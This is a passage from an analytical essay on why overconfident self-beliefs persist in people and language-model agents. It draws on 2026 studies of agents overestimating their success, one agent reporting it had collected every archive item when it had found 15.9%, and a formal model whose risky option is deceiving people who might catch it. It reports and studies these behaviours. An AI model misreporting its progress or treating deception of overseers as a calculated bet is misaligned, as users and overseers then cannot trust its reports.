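In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found overconfidence in agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks step by step. Some agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The estimates were best calibrated when the agents were asked to look for bugs. Butler's advice to imagine what an enemy would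 say is similar, because it also asks people to look for faults.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks before they began. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. These figures alone don't show that small models have less insight, because the least successful model would look the most overconfident even if every model made the same prediction. The models also received no feedback, so the test cannot show whether their overconfidence would last.

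An agent may also overrate its work because it cannot see what it has missed. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent had to collect every item from an archive. The agent reported that it had found everything when it had found 15.9%. When a second agent independently estimated the total, the system found 98.8%. Xie was testing his own system, so other researchers would need to confirm these figures.

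### Misreading and repeating failures

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave an agent based on GPT-5 five research problems from recent papers, without the papers' solutions. It beat the best existing method in one of 15 attempts. *ResearchGym* lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, but the agent also misjudged how its experiments were going. In one run, it started three experiments, wrongly took their empty progress logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled them after 52 minutes. In another, it checked a stalled experiment more than 55 times as if it were still running. A wish to look successful might explain the second mistake, but it hardly explains the first, which made the agent's work look worse than it was.

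When the researchers also told agents the main idea behind the published solution, results still generally fell short, which suggests that agents had more trouble carrying out an idea than choosing one. An agent that responded to a poor score by switching ideas would often have been fixing the wrong problem. The overconfident manager makes a similar mistake about her team, but because she is certain of her own ability.

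Some models repeat a mistake because it appears in the text they are processing. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models that had issued a faulty command and then received an error message. When the models chose among four commands, the probability of choosing the faulty one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Most of this increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error message. Gumaan concludes that the models were mainly copying earlier text. Telling them not to repeat the command did not help, but replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

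Deleting the record of the failure made the models repeat the exact command even more often. It put the model back in the situation that had produced the faulty command, and the model produced it again. The woman who forgets her mistakes with money is in much the same position. These models were far smaller than the leading systems, and they could have repeated the command without believing it would work. Repeating a failure doesn't by itself show that someone is confident, let alone that a wish is behind it.

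### Beliefs about actions that nobody tries

In the job experiment, a model learned the outcome only if it accepted the offer. If it wrongly believed that it could not do a job, it would decline and never find out that it could. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk–Nash equilibrium to prove a general version of this point. Their agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, which in their main example is deceiving people who may catch it. If the agent never takes the risky action, it gets no information about the risk, so its results cannot contradict any belief it holds about that risk.

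Whether it takes the risk depends on a threshold:

threshold = (value of success − value of playing safe) / (value of success − value of failure)

Suppose success is worth 10, playing safe 4 and failure −10. The threshold is then 6 / 20, or 30%. The agent takes the risk if it thinks failure is less likely than that. Suppose the true chance of failure is 50%. What happens next depends on which beliefs the agent can hold:

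- If it cannot imagine a chance above 20%, it keeps taking the risk. It settles on 20%, the closest it can get to the truth, and no number of failures will move it further.
- If it can hold any belief from 10% to 80% and starts at 20%, it tries the risky action, learns that the chance is about 50%, and stops. If it starts at 60%, it never tries and never learns.
- If it cannot imagine a chance below 40%, it never tries, whatever the truth is.

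In this example, playing safe is the right choice, so the agent's mistaken belief that the chance of failure is 60% does no harm. But the agent would still play safe if the true chance were only 10%. The risky action would then be worth 8 on average, twice as much as playing safe, and the agent would never find out. The pessimistic investors in Ba's model lose money for the same reason.

People who think they can do something are more likely to try it, so high opinions of oneself usually get tested more than low ones. They go untested when something else prevents the attempt. A man who could not afford medical school may be sure for the rest of his life that he would have made a brilliant surgeon. He need not be avoiding the evidence, since he has no way to get it.

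The proof assumes that the agent learns only from its own results, but the would-be surgeon could also learn something from his school marks in biology or from how similar students fared. The proof also describes an idealised agent, so it does not show that any particular language model or person holds beliefs with such rigid limits.

### Whether persistence needs a motive

The riddles and the petrified self both suggest that a false belief can last without a wish to keep it, so the fact that someone has held a self-view for years is poor evidence that they wanted to keep it. But a wish may still explain much of why false beliefs last in people without brain damage. Zimmermann's subjects remembered unwelcome feedback better when they were paid for accuracy, which memory loss alone would not explain.

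Healthy people also have the abilities these patients have lost. They can usually feel whether an arm has moved, and they store memories of most of what happens to them. The overconfident men in Bonn lowered their estimates of themselves during a short task. Ordinary writers and drivers may have no mechanism as strong as the one that keeps a patient from noticing a paralysed arm.

Language models differ from people in other ways. The models in the job experiment had nine offers to learn from, all within one piece of text, while a trucker carries two years of experience from week to week. The models also learned from human writing, so some of their optimism may be copied from people who did have motives. Training may also have given them something like a motive. Xu and colleagues point out that the systems used to score answers during training often favour confident, polished ones even when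 they are false, and users similarly reward flattering chatbots. A model could then sound confident because confidence had been rewarded, much as a job applicant's exaggeration is, without wanting anything when it makes a prediction.

Researchers can change a model's belief while keeping everything else the same, which is almost impossible with people such as Ellen. They can run the same model twice from the same point, as Gumaan did when he changed only the message after a failed command. They could also change only what the model has read about its own ability, then give both versions the same failures. If the version with the higher estimate of its ability gave the failures less weight than Bayes' rule allows, that false estimate would be helping to sustain itself.
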